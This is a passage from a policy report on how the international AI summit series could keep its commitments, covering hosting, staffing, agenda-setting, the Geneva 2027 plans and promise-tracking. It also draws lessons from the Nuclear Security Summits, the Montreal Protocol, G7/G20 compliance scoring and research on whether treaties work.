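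These bodies also produce work at regular or predictable times, so people notice when an annual report or a joint test prepared by several countries doesn't appear. The network's schedule is less secure because it depends on what its members choose to contribute. Britain described itself as the network's coordinator for 2026, and the members may soon have to decide who will do the job next year.

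This comparison rests on a handful of cases, none more than about three years old, and leaves out projects that faded before anyone noticed them. Even so, the surviving bodies all measure, advise or give money, and none of them can stop a company from releasing a model. That has probably helped them survive, since no government or company has had to obey them. A host who wants a body that can block a release will have to look outside the AI summits for an example.

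## Keeping the series going: hosts, staff, agenda and timing

The safety institutes and the scientific report have staff who work all year, but the AI summit series has none of its own. Each new host brings its own team, guest list and theme.

The summits' names changed with their themes. Britain held an AI Safety Summit on the dangers of frontier AI. South Korea's AI Seoul Summit added innovation and inclusivity. France's AI Action Summit had five workstreams, on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. Safety was only part of the workstream on trust. Before the Paris meeting, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that this widening was blurring the series' identity. India then held the AI Impact Summit and framed its aims as People, Planet and Progress, according to Research ICT Africa, a think tank.

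Hosts have good reasons to choose their own theme. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* suggests that Switzerland can build on each host's character. Bletchley Park, for example, where codebreakers deciphered Enigma in the Second World War, suited a meeting about danger. A government also has more reason to pay for a summit it can shape around its own interests.

The drawback is that nobody is responsible for a promise once the host changes, so the Seoul plan for risk thresholds could lapse without anyone having to explain why.

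### A core track and an open track

The most detailed plan for continuing the series is the Oxford memo that Velasco and colleagues published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who co-led the British negotiations for Seoul, and several researchers from Chinese organisations. They considered who should attend, host, staff the series and set the agenda, and how often to meet.

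On attendance, they would split each summit into two tracks, and this choice shapes all their other answers. In the core track, a small group of countries would negotiate on frontier AI, with the leading companies as members or observers. In the open track, a much wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public, with the host choosing the subjects. Governments would concentrate their political effort, including any declaration, on the core track.

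Velasco and colleagues compared this with simpler arrangements. A host that picks every guest can decide quickly, but the guest list changes each time and may look like favouritism. Fixed membership keeps discussions focused, though a few powerful countries may dominate them. A summit open to every country has the most legitimacy but finds it hardest to reach decisions.

Countries would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation. The suggested members are the EU and 15 countries. The EU and ten of the countries were in the inner group at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The other five are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

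Adding China and India would fill the inner group's biggest gaps, but the list has no country from Africa or Latin America. The criteria are also loose enough that a country with strong regulation and no frontier developer could qualify, so many excluded governments could argue that they belong.

Britain's two meetings at Bletchley Park already resembled two tracks. The Oxford plan differs mainly in that it would make the small group permanent and include China in it.

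### Choosing a host

So far, governments have volunteered to host. Velasco and colleagues considered four more formal methods:

- Core countries take turns, as in the G7. Everyone knows the order years ahead, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready.
- Countries bid and the core group votes, much as happens with the UN climate conferences. The winner will probably have enough money and commitment, though the contest favours rich countries and can cause political tension.
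- Regions take turns. This spreads the work more evenly, but the quality of the summits may vary.
- Two or more countries host together, as South Korea and Britain did. They share the costs but can reach deadlock if they disagree.

They recommended that regions take turns hosting, with core countries in each region bidding and the group deciding two years ahead. They also favoured neutral venues, so that the major AI powers would attend.

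These recommendations don't fit together well. Only core countries could bid to host, so Africa and Latin America would have no candidates unless the group admitted new members. Switzerland, the next host, couldn't have bid either, although it is about as neutral a venue as there is.

*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil society proposal on the OECD's AI policy website, offers more practical criteria. A host should already have AI policies and preferably a testing institute, take part in international work on AI, and be neutral enough to attract both the United States and China. The proposal names seven possible hosts, including India and Switzerland, drawing on a consultation and a poll of over 800 conference participants.

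Relying on countries to volunteer as hosts has worked better than the memo suggested it might. Switzerland and the Emirates each offered about two years ahead. Switzerland prepared its offer in close collaboration with India and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swiss officials told a workshop that Japan has also expressed interest in hosting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

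So the series has the advance notice that Velasco and colleagues wanted, without a vote. The remaining risk is that there is no agreed way to turn down an unsuitable volunteer, or to find a host if nobody volunteers.

### Staff

In the simplest arrangement, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from a troika (a working group of the previous, current and next hosts). The G20 has a troika, while the G7 relies on a small team that changes with each presidency. This arrangement is cheap and flexible, but teams keep uneven records and lose knowledge when people leave.

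At the other extreme, a permanent secretariat with its own budget would follow up on promises no matter which country was hosting. Governments would first have to negotiate its funding and agree on where to base it. The location affects trust. China might not trust a secretariat based at the OECD, for example, because China is not a member.

Velasco and colleagues recommended a compromise, in which a small core team would stay for several summits and each host would add its own people. The team could grow later if governments found it useful. They noted that this reverses the usual order, in which countries sign a treaty, the treaty creates a secretariat, and the secretariat organises the meetings. Starting without a treaty is cheaper at first but may make later negotiations harder, once more countries and subjects are involved.

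A core team would probably be the most useful of these reforms, because someone would have the job of noticing when a promise was due. The team could be small. The secretariat for the latest International AI Safety Report had 14 people, and producing that report is a much bigger job than keeping a list of promises and asking governments about them.

Finding an employer for the team would be harder. Britain has the most experience, since it supplies much of the report's staff and coordinates the institutes' network. But China might see a British team as another project of the original inner group. A Swiss team, or one that the three troika governments paid for jointly, would be easier to accept.

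### Agenda and timing

A host that sets the agenda alone has a strong interest in making the summit succeed, but it can drop unfinished work. Parallel workstreams, as in Paris, let specialists continue work on their own subjects, though the groups may lose touch with each other. An international steering committee could keep the summits focused on long-term aims if its members could agree. Velasco and colleagues noted that the Global Partnership on AI, an older initiative now based at the OECD, had used such a committee, and warned that this approach fails when outside members have no real influence.

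They preferred to have three successive hosts plan together, as governments holding the EU Council presidency do for 18 months at a time. A committee of core countries would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda on frontier AI. The host would set the agenda for the open track.

The plan has a large loophole, because hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". Under these rules, France might have had to put risk thresholds on the Paris agenda, but it could still have ended the summit without agreeing on any. France and the United States would both have sat on the committee, and neither wanted a summit about safety in February 2025. A committee cannot sustain work on a subject if its most powerful members lose interest, though it could make them drop the subject openly.

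Before the Paris summit, Velasco had suggested a simpler remedy, letting working groups carry over from one summit to the next. A group on risk thresholds could have finished its proposals after Paris and presented them in New Delhi. The group would have needed a chair and some staff time, but no new rules about who controls the agenda.

When Velasco and colleagues wrote, the organisers still aimed to meet roughly every six months. Meeting that often keeps pace with the technology but leaves little time to carry out promises or prepare new ones, and it is hardest on countries with few officials. A yearly summit with online working groups is easier to organise but may respond too slowly to changes in the technology.

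They recommended a yearly summit with one interim meeting of ministers and technical experts from the core group. At the interim meeting, participants would check progress on earlier promises, discuss the latest scientific evidence and prepare for the next summit. They acknowledged that this could create a two-tier system. But an interim meeting has become more useful since 2025, because the gaps between summits have grown.

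### What governments have adopted since 2025

In their update of 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues credited the series with growing participation and with naming its hosts through 2028. They found little progress on its internal organisation and again argued for two tracks, lasting staff, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. They worried that wider public engagement could detract from work on frontier AI.

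| Recommendation in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A core track on frontier AI and an open track | Not adopted |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead through regional turns and bids | Hosts known through 2028, but they volunteered |
| A small core team that stays for several summits | Not adopted |
| Three hosts planning together under a shared roadmap | Some cooperation between hosts, who still set their own agendas |
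| A yearly summit with an interim technical meeting | A 16-month gap before Geneva; the institutes' network meets separately |

The hosts cooperate informally. Switzerland prepared its offer with India, and the Emirates will co-chair in Geneva. These three governments would make up a troika if they decided to form one.

Governments have mostly adopted the changes that benefit a host. A country that volunteers early gets more time to prepare and more prestige. A core group would take some control away from the host, and permanent staff would cost money after the host's summit ended. Further progress probably depends on a host willing to give up some control or money.

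The original memo had five authors from Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing research group Concordia AI. None of them is among the update's 14 authors. Their absence may just reflect who was available, and not all the original authors endorsed every recommendation. But a core group on frontier AI needs Chinese support, and the original memo was better evidence than the update that Chinese experts might accept one.

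### Would a fixed structure drive leaders away?

Velasco and colleagues conceded in 2025 that political will mattered more than any particular design. They thought the early summits succeeded partly because hosts could shape them to suit their own interests, and partly because the leaders of Britain and France worked hard on them. A prime minister who is given an agenda by a committee has less to gain from hosting. Leaders' interest can also run out. The Nuclear Security Summits, for example, ended in 2016 after four meetings.

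This is a good objection to a fixed agenda but a weak one to permanent staff, since a team that keeps records and sends reminders doesn't limit the host's choices. Leaders also keep attending the G7 and G20, which have settled membership and a regular order of hosts. But those groups discuss everything from trade to wars, so leaders have many more reasons to attend.

Research ICT Africa complains that countries of the Global North have long controlled the summits. A permanent core group chosen mainly for its AI capabilities could make that control official. Velasco and colleagues anticipated the objection that "a small club of rich countries" would make decisions for everyone else. They answered that poorer countries could take part in the open track and in the UN, and that governments would periodically review the membership criteria.

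The open track is only a partial answer, because the important bargaining would happen in the core track. Some evidence also suggests that an invitation brings little influence. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that the summits had gradually opened up to researchers and civil society, but their meaningful participation remained limited.

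The core group could reserve a few seats for countries without frontier developers. Kenya would be a strong candidate, since it belongs to the institutes' network and helped write and run its tests. The group would still be small enough to negotiate, and every region could then have a potential host.

A broad agenda may be what persuades so many countries to attend. Velasco had predicted that senior people would not give priority to a series without a clear purpose, because the G7, the G20, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and others already competed for their time. The New Delhi summit is evidence against this, since it had one of the broadest agendas and still attracted several heads of government and the chief executives of leading AI companies. Attendance had fallen at Seoul, which kept much closer to safety.

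However, Velasco also predicted that a wider agenda would make it harder for hosts to build on each other's work and to keep track of what governments had agreed. That prediction has held up well. India drew a large crowd to its summit but did not revive the plan for thresholds or set a new deadline for companies' safety frameworks. The best argument for two tracks is that a host could keep the broad agenda and still assign a few officials to finish earlier work.

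### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Swiss government has chosen two priorities for the Geneva summit: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It said it wanted partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with a lasting impact beyond the summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

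Neither priority mentions frontier AI, and both are broad enough that almost any topic could fit. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, describes the framework as deliberately open to new developments. This leaves room for a core track, but equally for a fifth summit with its own theme.

BAKOM officials have publicly shown more interest in continuity than earlier hosts did. At an online workshop on 6 May 2026, they said they wanted to help give the series' work continuity, according to Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and civil society organisations concerned with human rights online. They were also considering how to institutionalise the summits without duplicating the UN's Global Dialogue or the ITU's yearly AI for Good conference, but they did not propose a secretariat or a troika.

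At the Global Dialogue in July, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said that Switzerland wanted everyone to take part in AI, including developing countries. He also wanted closer links between rules, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He added that AI governance had to be operational. Publishing an account of what happened to earlier summits' promises would be a good way to show what he meant.

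The first Swiss consultation did not start from those promises. The government asked the ICT4Peace foundation to hold a workshop in Zurich on 1 April 2026 for 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. ICT4Peace (2026) lists the five questions they discussed:

- What are Switzerland's particular strengths?
- Where do people most need dialogue, progress and solutions?
- Who would support or oppose a given political goal?
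- Which Swiss tools or services could the summit present?
- How could Swiss values of diversity and cooperation shape the event?

An online call for input using the same questions had brought 55 written submissions by the time of the report, according to ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* (2026). Asking about possible opponents was sensible, and few hosts would do it so openly. But three of the five questions were about Switzerland, and none was about what the series had left unfinished. A host that begins this way will probably organise a good Swiss conference, but it may overlook work inherited from earlier summits.

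Switzerland is also approving a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced one of them, a day-long conference near Lausanne on 10 November about how Switzerland could avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. Such events can produce ideas and involve people who won't get a seat in June, but they do not replace the interim meeting that Velasco and colleagues wanted, where governments would have to report their progress to each other.

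Money may limit what the Swiss can do. Rösti said in September that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The government has promised that sponsors' contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes, which is sensible, especially if AI companies are among the sponsors.

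Some Swiss politicians are already asking for more than a well-run event. Gerhard Andrey (2026) wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. He is a member of the Swiss parliament, so he can keep asking about the results after the summit.

### What outside groups want from Geneva

More than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government joined the May workshop. They split into groups for Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. Human rights came up first in every group, and participants wanted the summit to deal with both present harms, such as biometric surveillance, and the longer-term risks of frontier AI.

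They also asked for practical help, because organisations from poorer countries often can't afford to travel to cities like Geneva and some of their staff can't get visas. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI governance meetings, including the organisation's own. Travel grants would cost little compared with the rest of a summit, but they would not give these groups influence over the agenda. The North American group wanted Switzerland to guarantee that influence through a formal mechanism.

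The participants agreed on three basic elements of accountability: a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, reviews between summits, and some form of independent monitoring. One possible model was the traffic-light tracking used with the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. The Asian group suggested that anyone proposing a session should say in advance who would own any promise made there and how others would review it.

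Adding human rights, data centres and rare earth mining would make the agenda even broader, which Velasco warned against. The register does not have this problem because it would work equally well for promises about testing frontier models and promises about surveillance, so people who disagree about the agenda could all support it.

### Tracking promises from one summit to the next

The week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations, published *Building Momentum*, in which it promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments. It wanted to state what participants had agreed at all four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to give the Swiss hosts evidence and recommendations.

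In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a different tool, the Global AI Progress Hub, which will "begin to track actions emerging from international summits". It has invited organisations to document their own actions and progress in the hub. The public will get access in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. A separate yearly report will assess the evidence independently.

Self-reporting would miss the most important cases, because a company that has broken a promise has little reason to submit an entry. When an entry is missing, readers can't tell whether the company broke its promise or just didn't submit the form. METR's list of safety frameworks avoids this problem because anyone can compare it with the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul and see which are missing. Partnership on AI could do the same by starting with the promises and giving every signatory an entry,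 even if it stays blank.

Its independence will also need watching, because some of its partners help fund the work and some are organisations whose conduct it may have to assess. The yearly report could address this by publishing its scoring method and naming the funders. A tracker from a group with good access to companies may also get answers that a hostile campaign wouldn't.

A nonprofit cannot make a minister or chief executive respond to the tracker, however good it is, but a summit host can at least question them in front of their peers. Switzerland could set aside a session in Geneva for governments and companies to answer for overdue promises, starting with the risk thresholds and the missing safety frameworks. It could then pass the register to the Emirates, with a 2028 deadline next to each new promise.

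## What makes summit promises last: evidence from outside AI

The AI summits are only three years old, so their record can't show which promises last for a decade. Governments have made similar promises about other dangers, some of them long enough ago to check whether they lasted after the leaders who made them left office. The closest parallel is the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016.

### How the nuclear pledges worked

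President Barack Obama launched these summits to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. The United States hosted the first in April 2010 and the last in 2016, and South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the two in between. Like the AI summits, they were not based on a treaty. But the guest list was stable, with 47 countries at first and 53 from 2012, and the subject was narrow. Leaders concentrated on civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, and left out the larger military stocks.

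Every participant in the nuclear security summits had to accept each summit's communiqué, so it was full of caveats. The more useful promises came from individual countries. The American hosts asked leaders to bring a specific pledge, nicknamed a "house gift", and countries reported on their progress at the next summit. In 2010 thirty countries announced 67 of these pledges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Norway, for example, promised $3.3 million over four years for the IAEA's nuclear security fund. Countries had completed about 80% of the pledges before the 2012 summit.

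From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges called "gift baskets". They offered 13 that year, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. Only the countries that joined a gift basket had to agree on its wording, so a reluctant government could stay out without weakening it.

The most successful gift baskets had dated actions and specific reporting duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (2024). Countries that joined the basket on nuclear smuggling had to report what they had done since the previous summit, and the organisers published a list of each country's actions. The basket on information security offered 13 possible actions, and the organisers recorded which countries had taken each one. The AI summit declarations contain nothing comparable for governments.

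Estimates of the number of pledges vary widely. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 national commitments over the four summits. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives figures that add up to about 350, and reports that countries had carried out over three-quarters of those from the first three summits. The two counts probably differ because one national statement can contain several promises. Either way, pledge counts are a poor way to compare summits.

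### What the nuclear summits delivered

At the last nuclear security summit, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016). That was enough for 150 nuclear weapons, but only about 0.2% of the world's stock, which the White House put at roughly 2,000 tonnes. The small share understates the benefit, because terrorists need only one badly guarded site, and a country with no material left has nothing for them to steal.

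It is harder to say how much of this the summits caused. The Arms Control Association lists 14 countries that eliminated their HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in the summits. Removal programmes had started long before 2010, so some of the other nine might have given up their HEU anyway. But the summits probably made some countries hurry. Mexico and Ukraine both finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit.

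One of the achievements the Arms Control Association lists under the 2014 summit had little to do with the summits. Under a 1993 purchase agreement, Russia converted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons programme into reactor fuel for American power stations. This was about 130 times the amount Obama credited to the summits. The agreement lasted twenty years, probably because Russia earned money and the United States got both fuel and fewer potential Russian warheads.

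The summits also helped to bring a treaty change into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material set security rules only for international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to civilian material in domestic use and storage, but few countries had ratified the amendment by 2009. Summit participants aimed to bring the amendment into force by 2014. It entered into force two years late, but more than 80 countries ratified it between 2009 and 2016. Only 30 of those countries were summit participants, so more than half were never invited.

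Attitudes to inspections also changed, though less visibly. The IAEA sends teams of experts to review a country's nuclear security if its government asks. Before the summits, governments tended to see these visits as help for countries with poor security. After several leaders publicly promised to invite a team, an invitation became a sign of good practice, and some governments agreed to share the results. AI summits could try the same approach with outside testing of frontier models, since companies may also worry that inviting testers makes them look careless.

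### What happened after the last summit

The leaders had grown tired of summits and agreed that the 2016 summit would be the last. They approved action plans for five existing organisations to carry on the work, and 40 countries agreed to set up a contact group for the sherpas, the officials who had prepared the summits. Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, reviewed the results in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), as did Samantha Neakrase of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026). The table combines their findings with those of the Arms Control Association.

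| Successor | Inherited task | Later record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | Guidance, reviews and ministerial conferences | Still active, with fewer donors; no agreed ministerial declaration in 2024 |
| United Nations | Helping countries keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | Relatively little done under the plan |
| Interpol | Police work against nuclear smuggling | Significant steps in line with the plan |
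| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Exercises and workshops | Suspended because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together |
| Global Partnership | Paying for security projects | Shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats |
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | Keeping senior officials in touch | Dormant since the pandemic |

Holgate and Neakrase both want governments to pay more attention to nuclear security, so they have some reason to stress the decline. But Holgate is judging a project she helped to run, and the figures support her. IAEA teams carried out three security reviews in 2024, whereas before the pandemic they carried out five or six a year. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 country rankings, the median score of countries that hold weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points. This was the first fall in the rankings' history, according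 to the NTI Index's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. One former summit host has said that it no longer focuses on nuclear security.

The guest list explains part of the decline. The organisers opened 11 of the gift baskets to every IAEA member, but by mid-2021 ten of those had each attracted only one to three new countries. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said in 2016 that uninvited delegations objected to "instructions from a club of 53 nations". In the 2018 study by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate instead pointed to countries that had been active in the summits, which she said started most of the arguments at the IAEA's ministerial conference in December 2016. By her account, they disagreed about money, military material and disarmament, as they had before, but no longer had leaders pressing them to settle.

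A few parts of the work have survived. Three of the old gift baskets are still active: Belgium and the United States lead the one on insider threats, the United Kingdom leads the one on transport security, and Norway leads the one on reducing the use of HEU. The amended convention has also done better than the action plans. In 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, its members held a review conference and agreed on a text by consensus. Most of them then asked for another, which is due in 2027. The convention required the first of these conferences, so nobody had to persuade a new government to host one.

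Promises to remove highly enriched uranium have lasted best, because a country that has shipped its uranium abroad and converted its reactor doesn't need to renew the promise every year.

### What Russia's absence cost

Russia attended the first three Nuclear Security Summits but announced in 2014, amid its conflict with the West over Ukraine, that it would boycott the fourth. It said the UN should convene such talks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia pulls out of US-sponsored 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*.

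WGBH's *At Nuclear Summit Many Leaders But No Breakthroughs* (2016) reported that Russia's boycott all but ruled out a binding agreement that covered everyone. But the three summits Russia attended hadn't produced one either. Olga Oliker, a Russia specialist at CSIS, thought leaders might agree on stronger statements without Russia there to weaken them.

The immediate loss was therefore mainly the pledges that Russia might have made. These could have been useful, since Russia had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia’s Absence Should Not Be Focal Point of Summit* (2016), Russia had taken back HEU from 14 countries, although it had joined only three gift baskets. Some practical cooperation continued after Russia announced the boycott. In September 2015, it worked with the United States to remove the last HEU from Uzbekistan.

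Russia's boycott caused more problems once the summits had ended, because Russia belonged to several of the organisations that took over the work. In 2018 Holgate gave several reasons for slow progress, including Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy. The Global Initiative depended on joint American and Russian leadership, so it stopped when the two countries fell out. Russia's attendance in 2016 might not have prevented any of this, since the conflict over Ukraine was a cause of both the boycott and the later breakdown. Still, an AI summit host that goes ahead without the United States or China should expect to deal with the absent government in any UN body that takes over the work.

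### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a useful comparison because governments made it stricter over several decades, while most of the nuclear summits' successors lost momentum. However, it is a binding treaty, so a summit cannot simply copy it. The treaty, which every UN member has now joined, controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from harmful ultraviolet light. The first version, from 1987, covered only eight chemicals. It required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

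| Feature | Under the Montreal Protocol | For AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scope | A list of named chemicals | Bletchley Park had a narrow scope; later summits widened it |
| Scientific review | Expert panels report before governments review the limits, at least every four years | Yearly expert reports, but no international limits to review |
| Trade measures | Members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members | None agreed; American chip controls are not tied to a safety agreement |
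| Fund for poorer countries | Rich countries pay the agreed extra costs of complying | Some grants, such as Current AI's, with no safety duties attached |
| Tightening procedure | Governments can speed up cuts without ratifying a new treaty | None between governments |

AI comes closest on scientific review, where the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Scientific Panel both report more often than the ozone experts have to. But the ozone experts report to governments that are about to decide whether to change a limit. Ministers who receive an AI report have no such decision to make, so they can more easily welcome the findings and do nothing.

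Velasco and colleagues credit the treaty's success partly to its clear scope. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) gives more credit to trade. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs, so joining became more attractive. The article cites a similar rule in the main treaty on pollution from ships, which allows only ships that meet certain technical standards to enter ports. Shipowners who don't care about pollution still have a reason to comply, because they need to unload cargo.

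Advanced chips could serve this purpose for AI. Under Belfield's plan, only countries with certified safety rules could import them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A few governments could therefore enforce a chip rule, but they could also use it to hold back competitors, and countries that depend on imports would have good reason to suspect them of doing so.

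The fund made the trade measures fairer. Poorer countries had done little to cause the ozone problem and couldn't easily afford to replace their equipment. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s the fund paid the additional costs. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. An equivalent for AI could pay for testing staff and incident response teams in countries that agreed to report incidents.

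The tightening procedure starts with the expert panels' reports on the state of the ozone layer and on available substitutes. Any government can then propose faster cuts for a chemical already on the list. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor countries can decide. The new limit binds all members within months, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because each country has to ratify the change.

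Some AI treaty designs borrow this idea. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit on computing power. The EU already lets its AI Office update the threshold in its own law. A procedure like this would keep limits current, but governments would first have to agree on a limit.

The comparison has weaknesses. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job, whereas a model's dangerous abilities may be hard to separate from the useful ones people pay for. Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was again producing a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, without needing permission from the factories. Outsiders can sometimes spot a large data centre, but they can't tell from above what it is training.

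### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

Most summit promises have neither a treaty nor a fund behind them, and somebody has to find out whether governments kept them. The best-known scorers are two research groups at the University of Toronto, which have followed the G7 and G20 for many years. They work roughly as follows:

1. They pick out the specific promises in the leaders' texts and select a sample of the most important.
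2. For each promise, they define what would count as full, partial and no compliance.
3. They look for evidence of what each member did before the next summit, and give it 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none.
4. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage.

Suppose a government made 20 promises at a summit, then kept 11, partly kept 6 and did not keep 3. Its score is (11 − 3) / 20 = 0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so a scorer converts this to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2: (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, or 70%. This is the same as giving a full mark for each kept promise and half a mark for each partly kept one. The government therefore scores 70% although it fully kept only 55% of its promises.

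The G20's long-run average is also about 70%, and the G7's is a little higher. The G20 has generally scored better since the mid-2010s than it did at its first few summits.

A higher score may mean that governments have become more reliable, or that they have become more careful about what they promise. Suppose a second government also makes 20 promises. It keeps the 16 easy ones, such as continuing a programme that already has a budget, and breaks the four difficult ones. It scores (16 − 4) / 20 = 0.6, or 80%, which is higher than the first government's score. If it leaves out the four difficult promises next time, it will score 100% without changing what it does.

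The AI summits show how misleading such scores could be. Of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, nine met the deadline, one had only a draft and six had nothing that METR counted. Their average score would be (9 − 6) / 16, or about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, which converts to about 59%. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration mostly agreed to take note of voluntary projects, so they would score close to 100%, even though the Seoul promise clearly achieved more.

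The nuclear pledges have the same problem. The Arms Control Association found that countries generally promised what they could achieve, partly because they knew they would have to report back. This helps explain the 80% completion rate. An achievable promise can still be worth having, as the uranium removals show, but a scorer should also ask whether the government would have done it without the summit. A summit host could help by asking each government to state, with each promise, what it is already doing and what it will add.

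### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Binding treaties, which seem the obvious alternative if voluntary promises are often easy ones, appear to have a weak record. "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, drew on 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. The team found the studies by searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders.

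| Field | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | Consistent evidence of the intended effects |
| Environment | No measurable effect overall |
| Human rights | No measurable effect overall, and some signs of harm |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect overall |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect overall |
| Security | No measurable effect overall |

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest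 that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, possibly because each additional government wanted something softened. The effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, a well-prepared summit could achieve something even without a binding text. But governments may also change their laws before they ratify, in which case measuring from ratification would miss the effect.

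There are good reasons to be cautious about the review's conclusions:

- **The evidence is thin.** The statistical comparison used only 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. More than 250,000 treaties exist. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit.
- **Some successes are hard to measure this way.** Studies often compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that didn't. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, so nobody can make that comparison today.
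- **The studies measured very different things.** To combine them, the researchers converted the results into Z-statistics, which compare an estimated effect with its uncertainty. A very large study can produce a high Z-statistic from a small effect, so the combined figures are a better guide to whether treaties have an effect than to how big it is.
- **Enforcement may not be the cause.** Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties that they already intend to keep.

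The researchers chose their main comparisons in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking result. Their published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by field, enforcement and number of countries. However, it counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the later summary treats transparency separately.

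The finding on transparency seems to conflict with the nuclear summits, where public reporting apparently encouraged countries to finish their pledges. Both could be true, because the nuclear reports went to leaders who would soon meet again, while many treaty reports go to committees that few ministers know about. The nuclear pledges were also voluntary and mostly achievable, so embarrassment may have been enough to make countries keep them. It probably would not make a company abandon a profitable model or a government stop a military project.

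### The autonomous weapons talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, show how slowly governments can move when each has a veto. They began the talks in 2013, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. They didn't decide to start drafting rules until 2026. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

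Drafting will take more time. Two years would be quick for diplomats, but at the pace the Scientific Panel estimated, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would grow between about 11 and 64 times in that period. Although military systems may improve at a different rate, a text that describes today's technology in detail would probably be out of date before anyone signed it.

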